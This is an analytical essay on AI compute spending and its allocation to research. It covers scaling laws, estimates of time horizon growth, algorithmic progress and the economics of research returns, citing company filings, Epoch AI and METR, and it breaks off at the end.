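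Research's share of OpenAI's compute spending fell from 74% to 50%, which is the kind of dilution the sceptic's argument depends on, but the company's total capacity quadrupled in 2025. If research's share of capacity fell by the same amount, research capacity still grew by a factor of 4 × 0.50 / 0.74, or about 2.7. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, so research compute could shrink only if its share fell below a sixth or prices rose steeply.

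It is harder to tell how much of Anthropic's computing goes to research. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, gave outsiders their first audited accounts of the company, and an amendment in November added the third quarter. The table combines figures from Forlini, Parekh's newsletter on the filing, *AI* (2026), and Strauss and O'Reilly's *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026). The compute costs for the first and third quarters of 2026 follow from the growth rates that Strauss and O'Reilly give.

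| Quarter | Revenue | Compute costs | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.4bn | $0.9bn | $2.51 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | $0.72 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $0.48 |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | $0.58 |

In early 2025, these totals implied a minimum share for R&D. If Anthropic's revenue at least covered the cost of serving its customers, then serving them took at most 40% of the compute bill and R&D took at least 60%. Revenue is now larger than the whole compute bill, so the same reasoning gives no minimum. Anthropic's reported 2025 margin is too out of date to provide one. Serving customers then cost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue, and at that rate it would have cost $6.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute. The cost per dollar has clearly fallen, but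 R&D's share depends heavily on how far. At a hypothetical 30 cents, R&D would have received nearly half of the compute spending in the third quarter, and at 45 cents less than a quarter.

Strauss and O'Reilly want Anthropic to publish how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) it handles for customers and what each costs, which would narrow the range. They also point out that the prospectus leaves out how much of the contracted capacity is already in use.

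Anthropic typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so in the short run customers and researchers compete for a nearly fixed supply. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 144% while its compute costs rose only 64%, so Anthropic must have earned more per unit of compute used to serve customers, moved compute from research to customers, or both.

The next quarter's 77% rise in compute costs probably overstates the growth in compute. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute costs was for short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones. The filing doesn't give the exact premium. If it were 50%, and Anthropic had bought no short-term compute the quarter before, compute would have grown by about 47%. Compute has clearly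 grown over a longer period. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023.

By a rough estimate, about 19% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025 served frontier research, and about 2% went to final training runs. This assumes that all five leading developers split their compute evenly between R&D and customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, and that final runs took a tenth of R&D compute, as in 2024. The 19% figure could easily be off by half, but even then most of the world's AI compute was used for other things.

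### One training run against total capex

Bengio and colleagues estimate that a frontier training run costs about $500 million and expect the next ones to cost $1–10 billion. The four largest American spenders plan about $730 billion in capital expenditure in 2026. A $500 million run is 0.07% of that, and a $10 billion run would be 1.4%.

These percentages understate research's share of the computing because the cost of a run is rent for a few months, while capex buys equipment that will work for years. GPT-4.5 used its chips for about a third of a year. Renting them for the full year would have cost around $1.2 billion, and their owner had to pay up front for several years of use. The final run is also only the last stage of the work. If OpenAI's 2024 ratio still holds, a company that spends $500 million on final runs spends a total of about $5 billion on R&D compute.

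The remaining 99% of capex also matters to progress. Chips that serve customers earn the revenue that pays for later training runs, and their owners can move many of them to research.

The ratio does show that the size of a training run depends only loosely on the industry's total. Developers could run training ten times as large without any increase in capex if other users gave up the chips, and capex could reach a record without the largest runs growing.

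### How runs outgrow the chip supply

Each year, the compute used in leading training runs has grown about fivefold, while the computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold. Growth in the number and quality of chips sold cannot explain this gap by itself, because Epoch AI measures supply in H100-equivalents, which account for both. The runs must also have lasted longer, used their chips more fully, or taken a larger share of the supply.

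The growth of a run can be written as a product:

growth of a run = growth of world compute × growth of the company's share × growth of the run's share × growth in running time

The run's share here means its share of the company's chips while it is running, and utilisation is held constant. For OpenAI in 2025, most of these terms have rough values. The world's stock of AI compute about tripled, somewhat faster than the 2.5-fold trend in new sales. OpenAI's own compute quadrupled, because its data centres drew three times the power and its newer chips did more with each watt. OpenAI's share of the world total therefore grew by a factor of 4/3, and

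5 ≈ 3 × 1.33 × 1.25

The run's share of OpenAI's fleet and its running time together need to have grown by only 25% a year. Most of the extra growth came from OpenAI taking compute that would otherwise have gone to others. Even the 25% is doubtful, because Epoch AI estimates that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year and has little data on closed models after early 2025. If it grew fourfold, the largest runs only kept pace with OpenAI's fleet.

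A company can double the compute in a training run without adding chips by extending the run from four months to eight. But it then waits four more months for the model, while competitors release theirs and better chips come on sale, so it can do this only a few times.

### When the share runs out

No run can use more than all of a company's compute. Suppose that a run uses 10% and that its share doubles every year, which is what happens if runs grow fivefold while the company's compute grows only 2.5-fold. The share is 20% after one year, 40% after two and 80% after three. It reaches 100% after

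ln(10) / ln(2) ≈ 3.3 years

From then on, the run can grow only as fast as the company's compute, which grows 2.5-fold a year in this example. The date depends heavily on how fast the company is expanding.

| Growth of the company's compute per year | Growth of the run's share per year | Years from 10% to 50% | Years from 10% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 2.0× | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 3× | 1.67× | 3.2 | 4.5 |
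| 4× | 1.25× | 7.2 | 10.3 |

The scenario in the last row can't last ten years, because a company whose compute grows faster than the world's takes a growing share of the world's supply. In an example from Epoch AI, the two largest developers together hold 20% of world compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the world total triples. They would hold about 80% after five years. If their compute then grew 2.5-fold a year, a run that had started at 10% would reach the limit after roughly seven years in total.

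This is a rough illustration, and it leaves out some factors that would bring the limit closer. A company has to keep serving customers and running experiments, so a practical ceiling might be 50% or lower. The 10% is also an average over a year. OpenAI had about 200,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024, assuming its fleet grew steadily, and GPT-4.5 used between a fifth and a half of them while it was training. Its share of the year's compute was around a tenth only because the run ended after a few months. A run that already uses a third of the chips can double that share only once. After that, OpenAI would have to make the run longer to keep raising its share of the year's compute.

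Other omissions work in the opposite direction. Companies can raise utilisation, rent chips from a competitor as Anthropic has done, or merge. They may also stop wanting the largest possible training run if they find that experiments or reinforcement learning give more for the money. Reinforcement learning also makes the categories harder to separate, because much of its compute goes to generating answers, the same operation as serving a customer.

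The shares could also stop rising without a sudden halt in progress. Epoch AI expects no "wall", because companies would keep adding chips and training new models. But once the leading developers can no longer take compute from everyone else, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry's output. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require capex to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

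## What more training compute buys in capability

Training compute is growing fivefold a year. Researchers have measured closely how more compute affects a model's error in predicting text, but they have much less evidence about how it affects the tasks a model can do.

### Scaling laws

During pretraining, a language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Engineers score it by its loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss on a single token is 0 if the model was certain of the right token and about 3 if it gave that token a 5% chance.

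In 2020, researchers at OpenAI showed that the loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, along a curve of the form

loss = k × C^(−0.05)

where C is training compute and k is a constant. Relations of this kind became known as scaling laws. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord works out what such a small exponent means. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what remains. To halve the loss, a developer needs 2^20 times the compute, which is about a million. Data and model size have similar curves of their own: halving the loss takes roughly 2,000 times the text or 8,000 times the parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.

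A 2022 DeepMind study, known as Chinchilla after the model in it, found that the curve of loss against compute flattens faster than a power law. Ord counts this as even worse scaling. But some flattening is inevitable, because text is not fully predictable and compute can't push the loss below a certain floor. If the floor were 1.7, a fall from 2.0 to 1.85 would cut the total loss by only 7.5% but would remove half of the loss that could be removed.

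The size of the improvement also depends on the scale used to measure it. Loss is a logarithm, so e^loss gives the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between, which is about 400 at a loss of 6 and about 20 at a loss of 3. The same million-fold increase in compute therefore halves the loss but cuts the effective number of choices by a factor of 20. Neither figure shows whether the model can do a particular task, such as fixing a bug.

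### Why a small fall in error can matter a lot

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. In a worked solution to a physics problem, for example, most of the text is grammar, notation and repetition, which even a small model predicts well. Suppose that 2% of the tokens depend on following the physics, and that a larger model cuts the loss on them from 4 to 1. This lowers the average loss over the whole text by only 0.06, but it raises the chance of getting such a token right from about 2% to 37%, which could be the difference between failing the problem and solving it.

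Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. If a model fails at each step with probability e, its chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)^n. That chance drops to one half after 69 steps at a failure rate of 1% per step, and after 138 steps at 0.5%. Halving the failure rate therefore doubles the time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete half the time. In *Writing*, a collection of short pieces, Ord argues that a constant rate of failure per minute of human working time can explain how AI agents do on longer tasks. Ord also cites later work by Gus Hamilton, who found that agents do better on long tasks and worse on short ones than a constant failure rate predicts, so the assumption is only a useful approximation.

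### Ord's argument about rising costs

Ord's case against scaling starts with how much compute each visible improvement takes. GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Each model was clearly better than the last, but in most fields people would expect much more from 70 times the resources. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first full reasoning model, it published charts showing accuracy in a mathematics competition rising in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic scale. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore required multiplying the compute. Computer scientists usually take this pattern as a sign of brute force. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Ord said that after two more halvings of the error, each requiring a million times the compute, "probably it's game over".

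In Ord's view, better algorithms lower the constant in this relation but not the exponent. If methods become three times as efficient every year, reaching a given loss takes a third of the compute it took the year before, but the next halving of the loss still takes a million times the compute of the last.

If innovations make training three times more efficient each year, the gain over 13 years exceeds a factor of a million, which is enough to halve the loss with no extra compute. If many of these innovations help large runs more than small ones, as Davidson suggests, they also improve the exponent that relates loss to compute.

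Ord does not conclude that the companies are wrong to keep scaling. According to the Forethought essay, the value of an improvement need not be proportional to the reduction in prediction error. When the scaling laws appeared, a company could afford training runs thousands of times larger than any before, and scaling might eventually produce systems that could replace more than half of all human labour. Intermediate models can earn enough to pay for the next run, and if revenue grows faster than cost, scaling is a good investment even if it is very inefficient.

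A model's value can jump when its accuracy crosses a threshold. A model that gets 95% of invoices right may save an accounts department very little if somebody has to check them all, whereas one that gets 99.9% right could do the job. METR notes that some tasks are not worth automating until the success rate passes 98%. A company that wants AI to do research may face similar thresholds, so a modest gain in accuracy could matter a great deal, or hardly at all if the threshold is still far away.

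In later essays, Ord extends the complaint to newer methods. He argues that reinforcement learning scales much worse than pretraining, partly because a model may learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training. He also suspects that the dollar cost of AI agents is growing even faster than the length of the tasks they complete. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. This is compatible with Ord's claims, because the best available performance can get more expensive every year while the previous year's best gets cheaper. Ord is concerned with the cost of reaching a new level, which determines how much new capability a given training budget can buy.

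### A direct test on Llama and Qwen

Curves for the loss leave open how much longer a task a model can do after ten times the training. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, looked for that exchange rate directly. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C times an algorithm multiplier A:

Y = constant × (A × C)^γ

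The exponent γ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to training compute. On a log-log chart, models built with the same methods should lie on a straight line with slope γ. Better methods should raise the line without changing its slope.

Whitfill and colleagues tested this by comparing models within two freely downloadable families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because methods and compute improve together from year to year. Each developer had trained several sizes of model with nearly the same methods, so compute varies within a family while A stays roughly fixed. The researchers ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, although less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores.

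Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute. They let each combination of family and benchmark have its own starting level but fitted a single slope to all of them, and this slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. The points at the top end fell below the line, and the researchers think the training recipe may be the cause. Meta trained Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same body of text, but a run uses its compute best when the amount of text suits the number of parameters, so the three runs were not equally efficient. To correct for this, the researchers calculated each model's loss from its size and training data, then worked out the least compute that could have reached the same loss. With that adjustment, the slope explained 95% of the remaining variation, and the elasticity was 0.454.

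The table turns this into numbers, alongside the fall in prediction error from OpenAI's 2020 exponent. It assumes that algorithms stay fixed.

| Increase in training compute | Fall in prediction error | Time horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3% | 1.4 |
| 4.6× | 7% | 2.0 |
| 10× | 11% | 2.8 |
| 100× | 21% | 8.1 |
| 1,000× | 29% | 23 |
| 10,000× | 37% | 65 |

The two columns come from different models and should not be combined too precisely, but the contrast between them is large. If agents fail at a constant rate, ten times the compute cuts the failure rate by about 65% but the loss by only 11%. Ord's exponent of 0.05 therefore makes scaling look less useful for completing tasks than it is.

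Extending a model's time horizon through compute alone is still expensive. With fixed algorithms, increasing training compute fivefold each year roughly doubles the horizon annually. At that rate, going from a horizon of five hours to one of a working month, about 167 hours, would take almost five years and about 2,300 times the compute. METR's long-run trend is a doubling every seven months, so better algorithms must have supplied the rest of the gain. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that better algorithms made training about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a very wide interval of roughly 2 to 37.

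Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index allow a rough check. The three Llama 3.1 models read the same text, so their compute is proportional to their size. From the smallest to the largest, compute rises 51-fold and the score that Epoch AI gives rises from 115.4 to 129.0, which is about 8 points per tenfold increase. An elasticity of 0.454 predicts about 7.5, if five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The agreement is partly luck, since the smallest model's score has a 90% interval of 104 to 121. The index also levels off at the top. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters earned nearly 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, and going from 70 to 405 billion earned fewer than 5. (These figures use unadjusted compute, so the imbalance in the training recipe affects them too.)

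The levelling-off is the main reason for caution. Even after their adjustment, Whitfill and colleagues got a slightly better fit, 97%, from a curve on which the elasticity declines as compute grows. If it does decline, each doubling of the horizon takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. Even if the elasticity is constant, a doubling takes 3.5 times the compute at an elasticity of 0.55 and 7.2 times at 0.35. The data are also limited. The 30 points come from many fewer than 30 models, since the same model can appear once for each benchmark, and two model families from 2024 cannot represent the whole industry. The researchers do not consider the evidence decisive. They use the elasticity to forecast how far slower growth in compute would delay longer horizons, which assumes that it stays constant at scales well beyond those they tested.

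### Reasoning models changed the exchange rate

Neither family in the test contains reasoning models, which seem to have improved faster than ordinary ones. Epoch AI drew one straight line through ten ordinary models that set records on its index and another through 13 record-setting reasoning models. The line for ordinary models rises by 6 points a year and the line for reasoning models by 14. The reasoning line also started higher. In mid-September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, it stood at about 137 and the other just below 133, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the ordinary models' pace.

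Epoch AI fits a single growth rate to training compute since 2020, fivefold a year, with no break to match the one in capability. At that rate, a gain of 10 points came with about a 15-fold increase in training compute before reasoning models and only about a threefold increase afterwards. Both figures include the effect of better algorithms.

Outsiders know little about the compute used to train closed models since early 2025, so its growth could have sped up without their noticing. But the speedup would have had to be enormous to explain the change. If multiplying training compute by a given factor still added as many points as before, gaining 14 points a year would require training compute to grow about 43-fold annually, while OpenAI's total compute only quadrupled in 2025.

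Comparisons between closely related models show the same effect without any trend lines. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training the base version of V3, and R1 scored 139.7, compared with 133.1 for V3. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of one Qwen3 model, and the reasoning version scored 144.8 and the other 139.0. At the Llama rate of 8 points per tenfold increase in training compute, a gain of 6 points would otherwise have taken five or six times the compute. GPT-4.5, which came from the largest of OpenAI's training runs around that time, scored 5 points lower than o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

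Training compute understates the resources behind some of this gain because it excludes the compute needed to run the model. A reasoning model uses compute on intermediate steps every time a customer asks a question. Ord argues that most of the recent gains in reasoning come from this extra compute per answer. If so, part of the expense has shifted from research to serving customers.

It is also hard to say exactly when the change began. In an earlier analysis, with data going back to December 2021, Epoch AI found that growth rose from about 8 to 15 points a year in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out.

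### Testing for an acceleration

A bend in a curve is easy to find in hindsight, especially with so few record-setting models, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data only, checked how well the curve predicted scores over the following six months, then added another observation and repeated the process.

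Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the METR time horizon and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. On these measures, fitting separate straight lines to ordinary models and reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. But several curves that bend upwards continuously predicted nearly as well. Extrapolation is therefore difficult, because the evidence doesn't settle whether progress moved to a faster but steady rate, as the straight lines imply, or is still accelerating, as the curves imply.

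The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It tests whether models can write working machine-learning code in five attempts without outside tools. Developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on that setting, which may be why progress there did not speed up. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

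The measures that show faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The evidence for an acceleration is much weaker for the parts of research that depend on judgement.

### Faster growth in time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also suggested that the trend might have sped up in 2024, although only six models supported the faster rate. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

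| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

For models from before 2023, both columns use the old estimates. Growth has been faster in recent years on either set of tasks, but the new tasks make the acceleration larger, because they lowered the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the choice of tasks accounts for some of the apparent acceleration.

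Long tasks are a particular weakness. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In the January note on the method's limitations, one of its main authors at METR passes on a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025 if those estimates are consistently too long or too short. The author stands by the slope of the long-run trend but is much less sure of secondary results. Faster growth since 2024 therefore looks real, particularly as the ECI shows it too, but a yearly factor as high as 17 deserves little confidence.

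### A single gain or a steady supply

The gain from scaling up reinforcement learning may be a one-off, because it started from a small share of training compute. If it uses 1% of a model's training compute, a developer can multiply it by ten and raise the total by only 9%. If it already uses half, the same increase raises the total by 450%. A new method can therefore grow very quickly while its share is small, but then has to slow to the growth rate of total training compute. The post *METR Time Horizons* made this argument early in 2026, estimating that the time horizon had recently grown about tenfold a year and predicting a return to the older pace in 2026 or 2027.

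A one-off gain like that can still be large. If the horizon doubles every 3.5 months for two years instead of every seven months, it ends up almost 11 times as long as it would have been. With an elasticity of 0.454 and no new methods, a developer would have needed nearly 190 times the training compute to get the same extra length. A forecast of capability based on spending can be useful even if the return on spending varies, but not if it is wrong by that much.

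One reader of the post already saw signs of the slowdown in a chart of the horizon at 80% success, where progress appeared to stall after GPT-4, jump with reinforcement learning and then return to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3. This is weak evidence because METR fits the 50% and 80% horizons with a single two-parameter curve, so a model's 80% horizon can fall for purely statistical reasons when the model gets better at very hard tasks.

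Looking at companies separately gives a better argument for a one-off gain. In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, also by a factor of about two. On this reading, each company doubled its pace of improvement once through large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times, though others attribute Anthropic's later acceleration to AI helping with its research.

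The opposing view is that developers will keep finding methods of this kind. *METR Time Horizons* concludes that capability depends less on compute than people had thought, because a company can discover a new approach and scale it up with a fraction of its training budget. But developers also found important new methods between 2019 and 2023, and the seven-month doubling time already includes their effect. If new methods only keep arriving as they did then, progress should slow to roughly that older trend. Keeping up the recent pace would take more frequent or bigger discoveries.

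So far the slowdown has not shown up in the ECI. After a one-time jump, the index would have returned to growing by 6 points a year, but it grew by 14 a year from September 2024 to June 2026. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's reasoning trend, fitted to models released up to June, gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval reaching about 174. One score at the edge of the interval doesn't establish another acceleration, but it is hard to reconcile with a return to the old pace in 2026. Growth could still slow in 2027, especially if reinforcement learning has only recently become a large share of training costs, which the companies do not publish.

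## What experiments and researchers add through better algorithms

Much of the growth in time horizons has come from better algorithms, which companies also pay for by funding research. How much that spending improves algorithms depends on how hard it has become to find good ideas and on whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of compute.

### An equation for producing ideas

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. In a common notation it is

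dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency. If it doubles, a developer needs half the training compute to reach the same capability. dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. R is the amount of research under way, and θ is a constant that fixes the units.

The exponent λ describes how well researchers can work in parallel. Doubling R multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, so if λ is below 1, some of the extra effort is wasted, for instance because two teams try the same idea. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each 10% improvement takes the same amount of research as the last if β is zero, and more if β is positive.

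Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A:

g_A = θ × R^λ / A^β

This rate stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of research, g_R, and the bottom at β times g_A. Setting the two equal gives

g_A = (λ/β) × g_R

So in the steady state, the rate at which algorithms improve is proportional to the growth rate of research, not to the amount of research. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research doubles.

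If λ, β and θ are all 1, for example, the equation becomes dA/dt = R. A company that starts with an efficiency of 1 and does one unit of research every year raises its efficiency to 2, 3, 4 and then 5. Its growth rate falls from 100% in the first year to 25% in the fourth, just as the growth rate of a chip stock falls when the budget and prices stay constant. For a second company's efficiency to double every year, to 2, 4, 8 and then 16, its research must also double every year, from 1 unit to 2, 4 and then 8.

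Other industries look more like this example than like the case where β is zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on fields from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research. Whitfill and colleagues say the steady state is also a reasonable approximation for AI, because research compute grows so fast that an industry that departed from this path would close half the gap within months.

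### People and compute at OpenAI

R combines two quite different inputs. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider the form

R = K^w × L^(1−w)

where K is experimental compute, L is research labour and w is the weight on compute. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. The growth rate of R is then the average of the growth rates of K and L, weighted by w and 1 − w.

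Nobody has measured w directly, but research budgets give a clue. A company that wants the most research for its money will shift spending between staff and chips until an extra dollar achieves the same with either. At that point, each input's weight equals its share of the budget. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute took between 59% and 75% of OpenAI's research spending and settle on 0.67, which leaves 0.33 for labour. (Whitfill and colleagues later quote 0.67 as the weight on labour, which reverses the original.)

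The growth rates come from OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They are logarithmic, so a rate of 1.3 means that compute grew by a factor of e^1.3, or 3.7, each year. Staff grew at 0.85, or 2.3-fold a year, and Ho and Whitfill take algorithmic efficiency to have grown at 1.1, or threefold. Dividing the growth of the output by the growth of the input gives

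λ/β = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.95

Cunningham and colleagues get about 1, on the assumption that efficiency, staff and chips all roughly triple each year.

Returns of 1 are an important threshold for automated research. Suppose AI systems did all the research, and every gain in efficiency let the same chips run proportionally more of them. R would rise in proportion to A, and progress would accelerate by itself if the returns were above 1 and fade if they were below. This reasoning assumes that experiments never run short of compute. Some recent models have the same limitation. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 paper on how far AI can replace human thinking in research, leaves bottlenecks in training and experimental compute to later work.

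The estimate of 0.95 is too uncertain to show which side of the threshold OpenAI was on. It depends much more on the pace of algorithmic progress than on the weight w. Raising w from 0.59 to 0.75 lowers the returns only from 0.99 to 0.93, but the returns would be 0.6 if efficiency only doubled each year and 2 if it rose tenfold.

There are also biases in both directions. Ho and Whitfill's calculation omits research at universities and other companies, though OpenAI borrows ideas from them. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth of R and raise the estimated returns. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that training compute was growing rapidly over the same years. Crediting research with gains that came from larger training runs would make the estimate too high.

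### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models built between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. The estimate covers the period before reasoning models and is not very precise. A later calculation with updated data gave a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

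Whitfill and colleagues' later estimate of 3.5-fold a year comes from time horizons. They divide the horizon's growth rate by its elasticity with respect to compute to get the growth rate of effective compute, then subtract the growth rate of training compute. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows at a logarithmic rate of 1.19 a year, and dividing that by an elasticity of 0.454 gives 2.62. They attribute 1.27 of this to algorithms, which leaves 1.35, or 3.9-fold a year, for training compute. The subtraction makes the result very sensitive to the elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.55, algorithms would have improved 2.2-fold a year, and at 0.35 nearly eightfold. This helps explain why the estimate's interval runs from 2 to 37.

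Benchmark scores suggest a faster pace. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, with results from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold depending on the family of models. Their estimate rises to ninefold when they include only the models with the best algorithms of their time. Company leaders have guessed at similar rates. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, put the figure at about fourfold in 2025.

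Anson Ho, an author of several of these studies, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Most estimates of algorithmic progress leave out improvements in reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, because developers publish little about the compute those stages use. Ho's best guess, which includes them, is that algorithmic progress is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

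All these estimates come from models that companies happened to release. The 2024 study also assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Whitfill has calculated that this assumption might have made progress look up to nine times as fast as it was. Comparing two models directly avoids some of the statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which suggests an improvement of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. Progress of several-fold a year is therefore plausible, but no specific estimate is very reliable.

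### Gains that appear only at scale

If methods became ten times as efficient each year, they would have become about a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this odd because the two models' designs do not look that different.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find the source of the gains. They took a small modern Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and swapped its components for older ones. For each change, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Because the gains overlapped, the total improvement over older networks was 7.9-fold, rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying them together. Adding published estimates for innovations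 they did not test, such as better data, raises the total to about 76-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by varying the size of the training run. Before Transformers, the standard network for language was the LSTM, which processes text one token at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, and the gap kept widening with scale. Extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023, the switch to early Transformers was worth a factor of 352. The Chinchilla recipe, which puts more of a growing budget into data and less into parameters than developers had before, was worth 3.7 at that scale, and everything else 2.6:

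352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

This gain averages about 2.1-fold a year over 11 years. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms.

The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figure, which refers to 1.3 × 10^22, extrapolates by a factor of about 100,000. Few researchers have tried to scale up LSTMs, so someone might yet find settings that narrow the gap. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also looked for scale-dependent gains in their data on published models and judged them negligible. But a direct comparison of two designs at several sizes is better evidence than a statistical model fitted to mixed data, and the direction of the result seems more reliable than its size.

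If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a yearly rate of algorithmic progress means little without a baseline. A company could train the same design every year, a mixture-of-experts Transformer in which only part of the network works on each token, and change only the amount of compute. Measured against an LSTM, its algorithms would improve by 63% a year. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, they would stay twice as efficient from year to year, so their rate of improvement would be zero.

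Better data may explain much of what remains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of public model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they raised efficiency about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, far less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give. The largest runs used only 10^19 operations, so the experiments would have missed gains that appear only at larger scale. Patel and Han also think model research was valuable mainly because it made large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, a benefit that hardly shows up as efficiency in a small model.

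When gains from better algorithms depend on scale, it is harder to separate the effect of research from the effect of spending on training. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where T is training compute. If A is always larger than T, capability rises with the square of T. An analyst who expects it to rise in proportion to T will credit the rest to better algorithms. But once the company stops adding compute, capability stops rising, however good its researchers are. Real gains are surely less extreme, but to the extent that they depend on scale, the returns to research are lower than estimates that ignore this dependence, such as 0.95.

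### Can researchers make up for scarce compute?

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can take the place of another. Suppose wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a fixed supply of compute. When it is below 1, they are complements, and adding labour eventually achieves almost nothing. The Cobb-Douglas form assumes that σ is exactly 1. The general version, with each input set to 1 at today's level, is

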